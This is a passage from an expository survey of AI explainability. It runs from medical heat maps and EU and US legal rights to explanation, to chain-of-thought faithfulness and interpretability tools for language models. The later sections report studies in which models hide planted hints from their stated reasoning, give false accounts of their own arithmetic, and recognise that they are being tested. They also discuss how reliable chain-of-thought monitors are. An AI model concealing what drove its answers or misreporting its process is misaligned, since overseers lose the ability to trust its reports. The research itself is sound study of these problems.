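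Jabbour's view was that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. For example, an explanation might place coloured patches over the collarbones and spine on an 85-year-old patient's X-ray. The patches show only location, so to find the fault the clinician has to notice that pneumonia does not show up in bones, realise that bones reveal age, and guess that the model is using age as a substitute for signs of pneumonia. Someone in a hurry could reasonably assume that the colouring was imprecise, since the bones of the chest lie close to the lungs.

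Even a clinician who worked out that the model was using age would have no clear reason to reject its advice, because older people do get pneumonia more often. The model erred by treating age as decisive.

The problem is worse when the map highlights the right place. Suppose a model labels a shadow in the lower part of a lung as pneumonia, but it is actually fluid caused by heart failure. The heat map would mark the shadow, which is where a good radiologist would also look. But the map might look much the same if the shadow really were pneumonia. The doctor needs to know what the model took the shadow to be, and which of its features pointed to pneumonia rather than fluid. Unlike a heat map, MYCIN's rules gave a finding and a conclusion in words, so a doctor could dispute either.

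The statement "This model rates everyone aged 80 or over as likely to have pneumonia" would have been much easier to check. Jabbour's team could have written it because they had built the bias into the model, but with an ordinary model somebody would first have to discover the bias.

Other studies of medical images also give little support to heat maps. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with a model's prediction, and then with a heat map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the map added, but the second increase was not statistically significant. In another, 97 clinicians rated heat maps highly for trust and ease of understanding, but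 the study was only a survey.

Some results look more favourable. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but the study used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct.

### A refused phone contract

A doctor can ignore a model's advice, but someone whom an automated system has refused a loan or a contract can only accept the decision or challenge it, and needs to know whether there are grounds for a challenge. Since May 2018, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people in the European Union the right to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in purely automated decisions that significantly affect them. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, explained what this phrase requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

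The case began when a mobile operator in Austria refused a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a phone contract costing €10 a month. It refused because the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet had used an automated assessment to conclude that she could not afford the contract. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment to her. The company went to court, arguing that its method was a trade secret, and lost in 2019.

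CK still had no proper explanation. Dun & Bradstreet had sent her a score and said that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". Oddly, this information suggested that her credit standing was very good. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the 2019 ruling, decided that the company had done enough, and CK challenged this decision in a Vienna court.

The Vienna court asked an expert what the company would have to disclose. The expert's list included:

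- the personal data used, such as CK's date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value the company had assigned to her for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted a list of scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the information. Much like a rule trace, this would have let a competent person follow the whole calculation.

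The Court of Justice took a different approach, holding that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because the right is meant to let people give their view of a decision and contest it. CK might be able to recalculate her score from a formula with 40 coefficients and still not know which facts about her had led to her being refused the contract. Users of expert systems had made a similar complaint about long rule traces.

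The Court also held that a company cannot avoid the duty by saying that its system is complex. The customer must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used. If the company believes an answer would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The Court ruled that EU law does not allow an Austrian law that generally denied access in such cases.

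The words "actually applied" rule out a plausible explanation invented afterwards. Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how it had arrived at the result that led to the refusal, including why it differed from the favourable result it had reported to CK. The Court's two demands are hard to meet together for a learned model. A list of the model's operations describes what it actually did but is not intelligible, and a surrogate model that people can understand may give the wrong reasons.

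The judgment does not depend on whether Dun & Bradstreet's system had learned from data. A customer of a company that uses a hand-written formula has the same right and, from her point of view, much the same problem.

### Showing what would have changed the result

The Court said the Vienna court could accept an explanation in which the company told CK to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. Computer scientists call this a *counterfactual explanation*, for example "If your income had been €200 a month higher, you would have got the contract." Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell had proposed such explanations in 2017 with the GDPR in mind.

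Their method searches for the smallest change to a person's data that produces the desired result. In symbols, it looks for the altered data *x*′ that minimise

λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

Here *f* is the model, *x* is the person's real data, *y*′ is the desired output, and *d* measures how far the altered data are from the real data. λ is the weight given to reaching *y*′, and the search raises it until the output is close enough to *y*′.

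A counterfactual describes the model itself, and anyone with access to the model can check it by running the altered data. It does not require names for the numbers inside the model. It can therefore be brief and still accurate, which is probably why it appeals to lawyers. Lacave and Díez had recommended something similar for Bayesian networks.

However, many changes may lead to the same result, and the company chooses which of them to report. It could tell an applicant about her income and leave out that a different postcode would also have been enough. Some counterfactuals, such as "if you had been ten years older", are useless as advice. A counterfactual also shows only that income made a difference, and gives no reason to think the company was right to set the limit where it did.

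For images, a counterfactual explanation is an altered picture that the model would classify differently. The review of medical imaging describes an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned 118 people to see counterfactual pictures, LIME's explanations or another kind of heat map. People who saw the counterfactuals scored significantly higher on understanding, trust and satisfaction. The participants were not medical experts, so the experiment does not show whether such pictures would help a doctor catch a wrong diagnosis.

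### Article 86 and its date

In many organisations, a person makes the final decision after seeing a model's output. Article 86 of the EU's 2024 AI Act contains a separate right for these cases. The person affected can ask the organisation that used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk in Annex III, including hiring, education and credit scoring. It applies only when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

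Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right, so CK would still rely on the GDPR. The GDPR also covers more than the words "purely automated" suggest. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if another company relies on it heavily.

Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it may not have much effect yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act and postponed three sections of the Act's third chapter to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III. Article 86 is in a different chapter and kept its date. However, as FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) notes, the postponed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. An organisation could therefore argue that there are no high-risk systems for Article 86 to cover until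 December 2027. Someone seeking an explanation could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that the legislators would have postponed it too if they had wanted to.

Under the amended Act, the rules apply to operators of a high-risk system that was on the market before the new date only if the system's design later changes significantly. Read literally, this could let a private lender keep using an old scoring system for years without owing anyone an explanation under Article 86. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make such systems comply.

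The Act covers expert systems as well as learned models. The 2026 amendments give "expert and knowledge-based systems" a code separate from those for machine learning in the list of technologies that assessment bodies use.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires a lender to state the specific, principal reasons for a refusal or to tell applicants that they can ask for them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The official commentary says that a list of more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

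This duty is narrower than the European one because it concerns only credit, but it applies whether a person, a scorecard or a learned model made the decision. It also requires less detail about how each reason affected the decision. According to the commentary, a lender may write "length of residence" without saying that it was too short. An applicant can therefore receive a lawful list of reasons and still not know what would have changed the result.

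In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for Regulation B, issued guidance telling lenders that using a complex algorithm did not excuse them from giving specific and accurate reasons. The bureau also warned that post hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders had to be able to confirm that the approximations were accurate. It withdrew dozens of its guidance documents in May 2025, but the duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, not from the guidance.

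### One applicant, two systems

Suppose a lender's scorecard has a pass mark of 115 and an applicant scores 85. The commentary accepts several ways of choosing the reasons for refusal, such as comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed.

| Factor | Applicant's answer | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
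| Missed payments in two years | Two | 10 | 35 | 25 |
| Share of credit limit in use | 85% | 15 | 30 | 15 |
| Time in current job | One year | 20 | 22 | 2 |
| Age of oldest account | 12 years | 40 | 28 | −12 |

The lender's letter would give missed payments as the main reason, followed by the share of the credit limit in use. Both reasons come directly from the sum that decided the case. Each line adds its points regardless of the others, so the effect of a change is also easy to calculate. If a clean payment record is worth 45 points, having one would have raised the applicant's score to 120, enough to pass.

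Suppose the lender replaces the scorecard with a learned model that estimates the risk of default, and refuses anyone whose estimated risk is above 10%. The model puts the same applicant's risk at 16%. It has no column of points, so the lender runs it on altered versions of the application.

| Missed payments | Risk with 30% of the limit in use | Risk with 85% of the limit in use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 6% |
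| One | 7% | 13% |
| Two | 8% | 16% (the applicant) |

To rank the reasons with Shapley values, the lender has to choose somebody to compare the applicant with. If the comparison is a person with no missed payments and 30% of the limit in use, the applicant's risk is 12 points higher, and the formula divides the difference as follows:

missed payments: ½(8 − 4) + ½(16 − 6) = 7

share of limit in use: ½(6 − 4) + ½(16 − 8) = 5

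If the comparison is a person with one missed payment and 30% of the limit in use, the difference is 9 points:

missed payments: ½(8 − 7) + ½(16 − 13) = 2

share of limit in use: ½(13 − 7) + ½(16 − 8) = 7

The main reason for the refusal has changed, although the applicant, the model and the decision are the same, and both calculations are correct. A scorecard's reasons also depend on the comparison group, and the commentary allows more than one group, but the scorecard's points are part of the calculation that produced the refusal. The lender divided the learned model's 16% between the two factors afterwards, in a separate calculation.

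The same table yields two counterfactuals. The lender would have accepted this applicant with no missed payments (6%) or with only 30% of the limit in use (8%). The applicant cannot undo a missed payment but can pay off part of the card balance and apply again, provided the lender has not retrained the model. A letter that gave missed payments as the main reason would draw attention to the factor the applicant cannot change.

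An applicant cannot learn from either system why a factor predicts default, and American law does not require the lender to explain it. In the commentary's example, if the age of the applicant's car was a reason for the refusal, the lender must say so, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan.

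## Language models: stated reasons and translated activity, 2022–2026

When asked why it gave an answer, a language model can give reasons in fluent English, whereas a lender's model returns only a number that somebody else has to turn into reasons. MYCIN's WHY command also answered in English, but it translated the rule the system was trying to apply. A language model produces its reasons by the same process as the rest of its text, and they may not describe how it reached the answer.

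That process works one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model is a neural network that takes in the text so far and calculates a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The network can draw on what it computed for earlier tokens, but nothing ensures that it reports that computation accurately. It has also learned from human writing how people usually answer the question "Why?"

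A model can also write text before its answer, and the answer can depend on that text. In 2022 researchers found that models did better on reasoning problems if they wrote out the steps first, and they called this text a *chain of thought*. Developers have since trained "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought, mainly by rewarding correct final answers. A reader can follow a chain of thought from the question to the conclusion, much like a rule trace. MYCIN's trace had to match its computation because the program recorded each rule as it ran, but researchers have to test whether a chain of thought matches the model's computation.

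### Planting a hint

The usual test is to influence a model's answer in a known way and check whether its stated reasoning mentions the influence. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues placed solved examples before a question, with (A) as the right answer to every example. Models then chose (A) more often on the new question, but their reasoning gave other grounds for the choice and did not mention the pattern.

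Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tried this on reasoning models in 2025. The experiment had four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to one of the options, such as an expert's opinion or what looks like an answer key.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switched to the hinted option.
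4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than the others, so reasoning that looked thorough was not evidence that the model had disclosed the hint. In another test, the rewards used in training led models to exploit hints more often, but the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

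Young repeated the experiment in 2026 with 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. Five kinds of hint added text to the question, and these produced 10,276 switches. A sixth kind moved the wrong answer to the first position and had little effect. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each chain of thought depended on the hint. Young's second method counted any mention of certain key phrases as disclosure and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three other models.

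| Hint | Disclosed, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Disclosed, according to key phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data about the question contain the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |
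| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

Young concludes from the first column that models are least open about social pressure and most open about breaking rules. The second column doesn't support this, since the professor's opinion rises from second-lowest in the first column to highest in the second. A chain of thought can mention the professor's opinion, set it aside, and then give a different argument for the professor's answer. The phrase-matching method counts that as disclosure, while Claude Sonnet 4 could reject it because it was asked whether the answer depended on the opinion.

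A disclosure rate therefore means little unless the reader knows what counted as disclosure. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% with Young's main method, almost twice its score in 2025. Young thinks the likely causes are more explicit hints, a looser standard for disclosure and possible updates to the model. Some switches between answers may also have been unrelated to the hint, because any change to a prompt can alter a model's answer when two answers were about equally likely.

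The differences between models are harder to dismiss, because the same judge scored all 12 on the same questions. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash disclosed the hint in 39.7% of cases and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale in 89.9%. Size did not predict the disclosure rate. Two models with 32 billion parameters each disclosed it in 56.3% and 81.0% of cases, so training probably matters more than size.

Most users of these models read the final answer and skip the reasoning. Using a rough keyword count, Young found that about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young describes this as suppression, though it may be partly because the final answer is usually a short summary. In either case, a user who reads only the answer is misinformed.

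Explanations that a model gives afterwards seem to be even less reliable. In an experiment described in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted their own reasoning into models' chains of thought. The insertions reliably changed the output, but when asked, the models rarely mentioned this influence. They almost never mentioned the inserted reasoning when it was blatantly objectionable and had obviously caused the change.

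Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites models that answer "yes" to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" If a model gives a plausible argument each time, at least one argument supports a false answer, and a reader who saw only that argument might have no reason to doubt it.

### Reasoning that the answer depends on

Using a hint takes almost no work. A model can pick the option the professor favoured without writing anything down, so the chain of thought is free to discuss something else. Harder problems leave less room for this. Suppose a model cannot multiply 37 by 48 in a single pass through the network, and writes:

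37 × 50 = 1,850, and 1,850 − 74 = 1,776

An experimenter can test whether a model is using its own text by changing 1,850 to 1,860 and letting the model continue. If the model arrives at 1,786, the written figure is part of its calculation, as a number on paper is for a person doing long multiplication. If it still arrives at 1,776, it got the answer some other way.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies that support this reply. Both found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) uses inserted errors like the one above to connect the causal role of a chain of thought with the difficulty of the task. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a test in which researchers make the model unlearn the knowledge behind a step, instead of changing the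 step's wording, and see whether its answer changes.

This is a substantial reply for someone monitoring a model for dangerous behaviour. A plan to break into a computer system has many steps, and if a model has to write them down, a monitor can read them. A low score on a hint test doesn't contradict this, because the test measures whether a model mentions a fact it could easily leave out.

Even when a model needs its written reasoning to reach an answer, that reasoning may be hard to interpret. The model can keep writing long after its answer is fixed, which some researchers call "performative" reasoning, and a reader can't easily tell where the useful part stopped. The words a model uses to store an intermediate result also may not mean exactly what a reader takes them to mean.

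The reply also depends on which tasks models cannot do without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, fewer tasks will require written reasoning, and more of the explanation will have to come from the network's internal numbers.

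### Splitting activations into features

In a language model, the activations for one token at one layer are a long list of numbers, most of which have no obvious meaning on their own. One explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than the list has numbers, so each concept is a pattern across many numbers and the patterns overlap.

A *sparse autoencoder* tries to separate the patterns. It is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuilds each activation by adding up a few of them. In symbols, training minimises

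‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

where *x* is the activation, *x̂* is the rebuilt version, and λ sets the price of using features. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, (1.2, 1.6), and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could rebuild the activation exactly from 1.2 of the first direction and 1.6 of the second, at a cost of λ × 2.8. It could also use 2 of the third direction alone, at a cost of λ × 2. The penalty favours the single feature. Real activations have thousands of numbers, and the dictionary can have millions of entries.

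These features are at first identified only by number, like the name G0034 that McDermott recommended for a program's main loop. A person or another language model then reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and gives it a label, such as "Texas". OpenAI automated this labeling in 2023 for individual neurons in the language model GPT-2. The standard check is whether someone who knows only the label can predict where the feature will be active in new text.

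Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out two weaknesses. The training procedure rewards accurate rebuilding, whether or not anyone can interpret the features. A label can also predict well by describing something that merely accompanies the real cause. If every passage about Texas in the sample also mentioned oil, the label "Texas" would predict well for a feature that responded to oil. Similarly, the label "giraffe" would have predicted well for the network that sorted giraffes by the grass behind them.

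Some researchers doubt that the separation is necessary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread its best-known evidence for superposition. One neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer made sense. Cammarata blames ordinary faults in the network's design and weak tools for examining it. With those faults fixed and the training data and model size unchanged, he finds 99 to 100% of the last-layer neurons easy to interpret. He extends the claim to language models with trillions of parameters as a working hypothesis. If it is right, researchers can study a model's own neurons without a second network to split them up.

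### From Dallas to Austin

A list of active features shows what a model is computing at one point, but not how one part of the computation leads to another. An *attribution graph* adds arrows that show estimates of how much each feature contributed to later features and to the output. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic made one for Claude 3.5 Haiku as it answered a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model answered "Austin", and the graph showed that a feature labelled "Texas" became active on the way to that answer.

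The arrows were a hypothesis, so the researchers tested them by changing the model's activations. They replaced the Texas feature with a California feature and ran the rest of the network, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is a much stronger test than asking whether the label sounds right, because if the account of the middle step were wrong, the predicted change probably would not have happened.

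MYCIN's history tree contained similar intermediate steps, with the organism's category coming between the laboratory result and the organism's identity. MYCIN produced this tree automatically as it ran, but obtaining the steps from a language model took more work. Lindsey and colleagues had to train a replacement network to imitate the model's internal computations with readable parts, then trace the contributions within it for a single prompt and interpret the result by hand.

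The replacement model could give the same answers as the original but compute them differently. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set a stricter standard than matching answers, *explanatory* faithfulness, which requires the values that the explanation gives at each layer to be close to the model's own activations at that layer. The Sacramento experiment reduces the concern about the replacement because the researchers read the answer from the original model, but the feature they changed still came from the replacement. Šekrst and Geld regard the experiment as the best standard available, with that limitation.

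### 36 + 59

Attribution graphs let researchers compare what a model does with its own account of what it did. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's popular article on this research, examines whether Claude's explanations are faithful or sometimes made up, with an arithmetic problem as the clearest case.

The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the sum 36 + 59, and it answered 95. The graph showed two parallel paths. One added approximate values, something near 36 and something near 60, to get a total near 92. The other used only the last digits, applying a learned rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Neither path is enough alone, but if the first narrows the total to ten consecutive numbers, say 88 to 97, only 95 ends in 5.

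When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the method taught in schools. It wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 95. The graph contains no step in which the model carries a 1.

The model learned to describe addition from texts in which people explain it, and it learned to add because training adjusted its weights until its totals were correct. Nothing in the training required the description to match the method, so the mismatch can be explained without assuming that the model was hiding anything.

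The answer about carrying is a good educational explanation: it correctly describes the method a teacher would give, and a child could use it to add other numbers. But it is false as a report on the model's computation, and an engineer trying to find out why a model gets certain sums wrong would waste time looking for a faulty carry. REX's reconstructed accounts were also good explanations but false reports of the system's computation, though REX's designers had separated explanation from problem-solving on purpose.

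The network can add 36 and 59 before it writes a word, so this example doesn't show whether a model's written working contributes to its answer on harder problems. If the numbers had 20 digits each and the model had to write out the carries to get the total right, the school method it wrote down could be the method it was using.

### Putting activations into sentences

Graphs like this one are slow to make and take training to read. Since 2024 several groups have tried to use language models instead, feeding one model's activations into another and asking for a description. Some of these systems, called activation oracles, are trained on questions whose answers the researchers already know. If the first model was given a hidden instruction to talk about quantum mechanics, the oracle learns to find that subject in the activations. This limits the training to facts that researchers can establish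 independently. The question can also suggest an answer, so an oracle asked whether a model's activations represent its user as Russian may just guess yes.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to train without known answers. Their system starts from two copies of the model they want to understand, and works as follows:

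1. The researchers run text through the original model and record its activation for one token, at a single layer.
2. The first copy, the *verbalizer*, receives this activation in the place where it would normally receive a word. It writes a description made up of four or five short passages.
3. The second copy, the *reconstructor*, sees only the description and tries to produce the original activation from it.
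4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the difference, and rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that led to a close match.

If *h* is the activation, *z* the description and *R*(*z*) the reconstruction, the two copies learn to minimise the average of ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖². Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as

score = 1 − (error of the reconstructions) / (error of always guessing the average activation)

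If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the reconstructions give an error of 3, the score is 0.7. The scores reached 0.6 to 0.8 for three Claude models.

The formula doesn't require readable English, so the verbalizer could end up using a private code. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the score rose. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of ordinary passages, and added a penalty for drifting from that style. To check for a hidden code, they paraphrased the finished descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

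The researchers used the method to investigate why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions of its activations mentioned the user's supposed native language well before the model began to reply, and in one case before the prompt contained any plausible clue. The researchers suspected, and then found, training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had been left in the original language.

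Researchers can also test a description by editing it. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme for "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the description of its activation at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, along with related words. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. When the added difference was strong enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and about half the time it produced the intended kind of ending, such as "a ferocious mouse". Other attempts were odd or incoherent.

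Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a harder test, in which an automated investigator had to discover the hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. The investigator could not search the training data that had implanted the motive. It succeeded in 12 to 15% of attempts with natural language autoencoders and in less than 3% without them, even when it had other interpretability tools.

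### Details that were never there

The descriptions contain many false statements. For a passage on Korean history, one description named a source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. The researchers therefore read the descriptions for repeated themes and give little weight to single details.

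Claims about what the model was thinking are the reason for using the method, but they are much harder to check than an invented quotation, which anyone can catch by looking at the text. For 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems, the descriptions indicated that Claude knew it was being tested, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. When the researchers rewrote test questions to look more like real requests, measured awareness stayed level or fell.

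Šekrst and Geld accept that something in the activations distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but they deny that anyone has shown it to be a belief. It might instead reflect the artificial tone of the prompt or the layout of a benchmark question, and it would still respond to all the changes the researchers made in the same way a belief would.

They object mainly to the round trip itself, because the reconstructor needs a description that identifies the activation, and a description can do that without explaining it. For example, a false sentence about a Korean source might help the reconstructor find the right region of activations, because the verbalizer tends to write such sentences about Korean history. The objection seems correct about the score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the pattern was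 too noisy to tell whether any particular claim was true.

The best check is therefore a method that does not rely on the description. In one case, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum with the answer 491 and a calculating tool rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and gone back to that figure. An attribution graph supported this, since a feature for numbers ending in 91 outweighed one for numbers ending in 92. The agreement between two independent methods makes the explanation fairly convincing, but using the second method takes the labour that the descriptions were supposed to save.

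Researchers are also trying to improve the descriptions themselves. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) evaluates each claim separately for whether it is true of the activation and grounded in it. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, argue that predicting a single activation is too weak a test. Suppose activations were single numbers. One description fits −1 and +1 equally often. Another fits 0 three-quarters of the time, and −2 and +2 one-eighth of the time each. For both descriptions, the best single guess is 0 and the average squared error is 1, so the round trip gives them the same reward although they mean different things. Lek and colleagues instead train the reconstructor to model the whole range of activations that fit a description. On three families of open models, this limited the growth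 of invented details during training and kept the descriptions as useful as before.

Simpler tools do not produce sentences. The Jacobian lens, for example, applies one fixed linear calculation per layer to read out the concepts a model represents at its middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) helped refine it in *Circuits Updates*. The lens is presumably less able to produce a made-up explanation than a second language model is, but the reader has to work out how the concepts fit together.

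It is also unclear how much these tools add to a careful reading of the model's own text. *Would this change your answer?* tested explanations by changing something about the situation and checking whether the model's behaviour changed. With Qwen3-8B, a small open model, predictions from the transcript alone scored 0.87 when reasoning was switched on, where guessing would score 0.5. Interpretability tools did not improve on this score. This result is compatible with Anthropic's audits, in which the tools found things that were not in the transcripts, but the tools may help mainly when the transcript lacks the relevant information.

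### Useful readings without a complete account

For years the most ambitious researchers hoped to explain a network completely by breaking it into understandable pieces and showing how they work together. Two leading groups have moved away from this goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a turn from "ambitious reverse-engineering" towards problems where they could measure progress. Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic in December 2026, emphasizing work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months.

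Lindsey thinks that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, but that translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on such translations, but does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

One obstacle is the compute required. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for every activation it reads, which makes it impractical to cover a transcript of more than about ten thousand tokens. A monitor has to choose which activations to read and may miss the relevant sentence. In a test of whether Claude would resort to blackmail, the researchers sampled 50 tokens from responses thousands of tokens long. The descriptions showed less awareness of being tested than Claude had openly expressed, apparently because few of the samples fell near the passage where Claude expressed it.

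AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that a complete account of a model was never a reasonable aim. A model can take up a terabyte, and no description short enough for a person to grasp could include everything that matters in it. Rule systems had a milder form of this problem, since XCON's engineers could read each rule and still not foresee the effect of changing it. A partial account can still be valuable if it answers someone's question. The investigators of the Russian replies, for example, found the fault they were looking for in the training data without knowing how the rest of the model worked.

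### Concepts without a human name

All these methods produce explanations in human language, so they work only if human language can describe, or be extended to describe, what the network represents. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this assumption the *Principle of Explanatory Optimism*, the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms a network learns when it learns to handle new cases. They argue that explaining networks from the inside cannot succeed unless the conjecture is true. AI Frontiers criticizes the assumption because nobody has shown that the reasoning inside a model consists of steps a person could grasp.

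There is some evidence on each side of the question of whether people can understand a language model's computations. The features for Texas, rhymes and last digits were easy to name, but researchers tend to publish the cases they can explain, so these features may not be typical. The two-path method of addition is perhaps more instructive, because it shows that people can understand a computation they don't use themselves. Hardly anyone adds 36 and 59 that way, but a paragraph of ordinary English is enough to describe it.

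The verbalizer's scores also leave room for doubt, since a score of 0.7 means that the translation lost 30% of the variation in the activations. The missing part may be fine detail that would not fit into 500 tokens, or it may include something English has no words for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that some information may be "unverbalizable". For instance, a model with an implanted trigger for bad behaviour may be unable to describe the trigger even though other tools can detect it in the activations. The researchers do not know how common this is, though it had not hindered their own audits.

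Hewitt and colleagues doubted that labels such as "sentiment" match what a network represents, and they developed a method for coining new words. A language model stores a list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. The researchers add a new token and train only its numbers, using examples of the behaviour that the word should stand for. A user can then put the word into a request like any other. Their first examples were a word for responses of a certain length and another for more varied responses.

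TCAV also uses examples to find a direction inside the network, but its user already has a concept and wants to know whether the network uses it. A new word can be attached to a behaviour that people have no good name for, and they can then learn its meaning from how the model uses it. In follow-up work, the group asked models to define their new words in English and tested whether putting each definition into a prompt had the same effect as the word. Some definitions contained what the group called machine-only synonyms, ordinary words that produced the behaviour in a model although no human reader would see the connection.

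Those synonyms are a real mismatch between human and machine usage. But people already had words for all the behaviours, such as giving short or wrong answers, because the researchers had to choose the examples. Researchers have therefore used the method to teach a model new words, but not yet to give people a word for something that only the model had represented.

Lacking a name for a concept is a smaller obstacle than being unable to understand it. In *Mapping Knowledge Representations to Concepts* (2022), Holmberg, Davidsson and Linde compare interpreting a network to what the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called explication, which replaces a vague concept with a more exact one. They leave this task to subject specialists, who can judge whether a pattern in the network deserves its own concept. Chess players have long learned ideas from examples before anyone named them, and grandmasters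 have since learned some from a program that taught itself the game.

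## Teaching people what learned systems have found, 1988–2026

In 1977 Kenneth Thompson of Bell Telephone Laboratories presented a chess program for the ending of king and queen against king and rook. It looked up its moves in a table that Thompson had computed for every possible position. International Masters took the side with the queen, which ought to win, but failed repeatedly because the program defended in ways they found bizarre. They wanted to ask about its strategy, but according to Donald Michie, quoted in *One-way Explainability Isn't The Message* (Srinivasan, Bain and Coiera, 2022), the answer was always "It's in the table." Michie worried that if a similar program running a factory or a transport network did something equally strange, its supervisors could not tell whether it had malfunctioned.

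In 1988 Michie proposed three criteria for a program that learns:

- **Weak:** its predictions improve as it gets more data.
- **Strong:** it also states what it has learned in symbols that people can read.
- **Ultra-strong:** it also teaches people what it has learned, so that they perform better than people who study the same data on their own.

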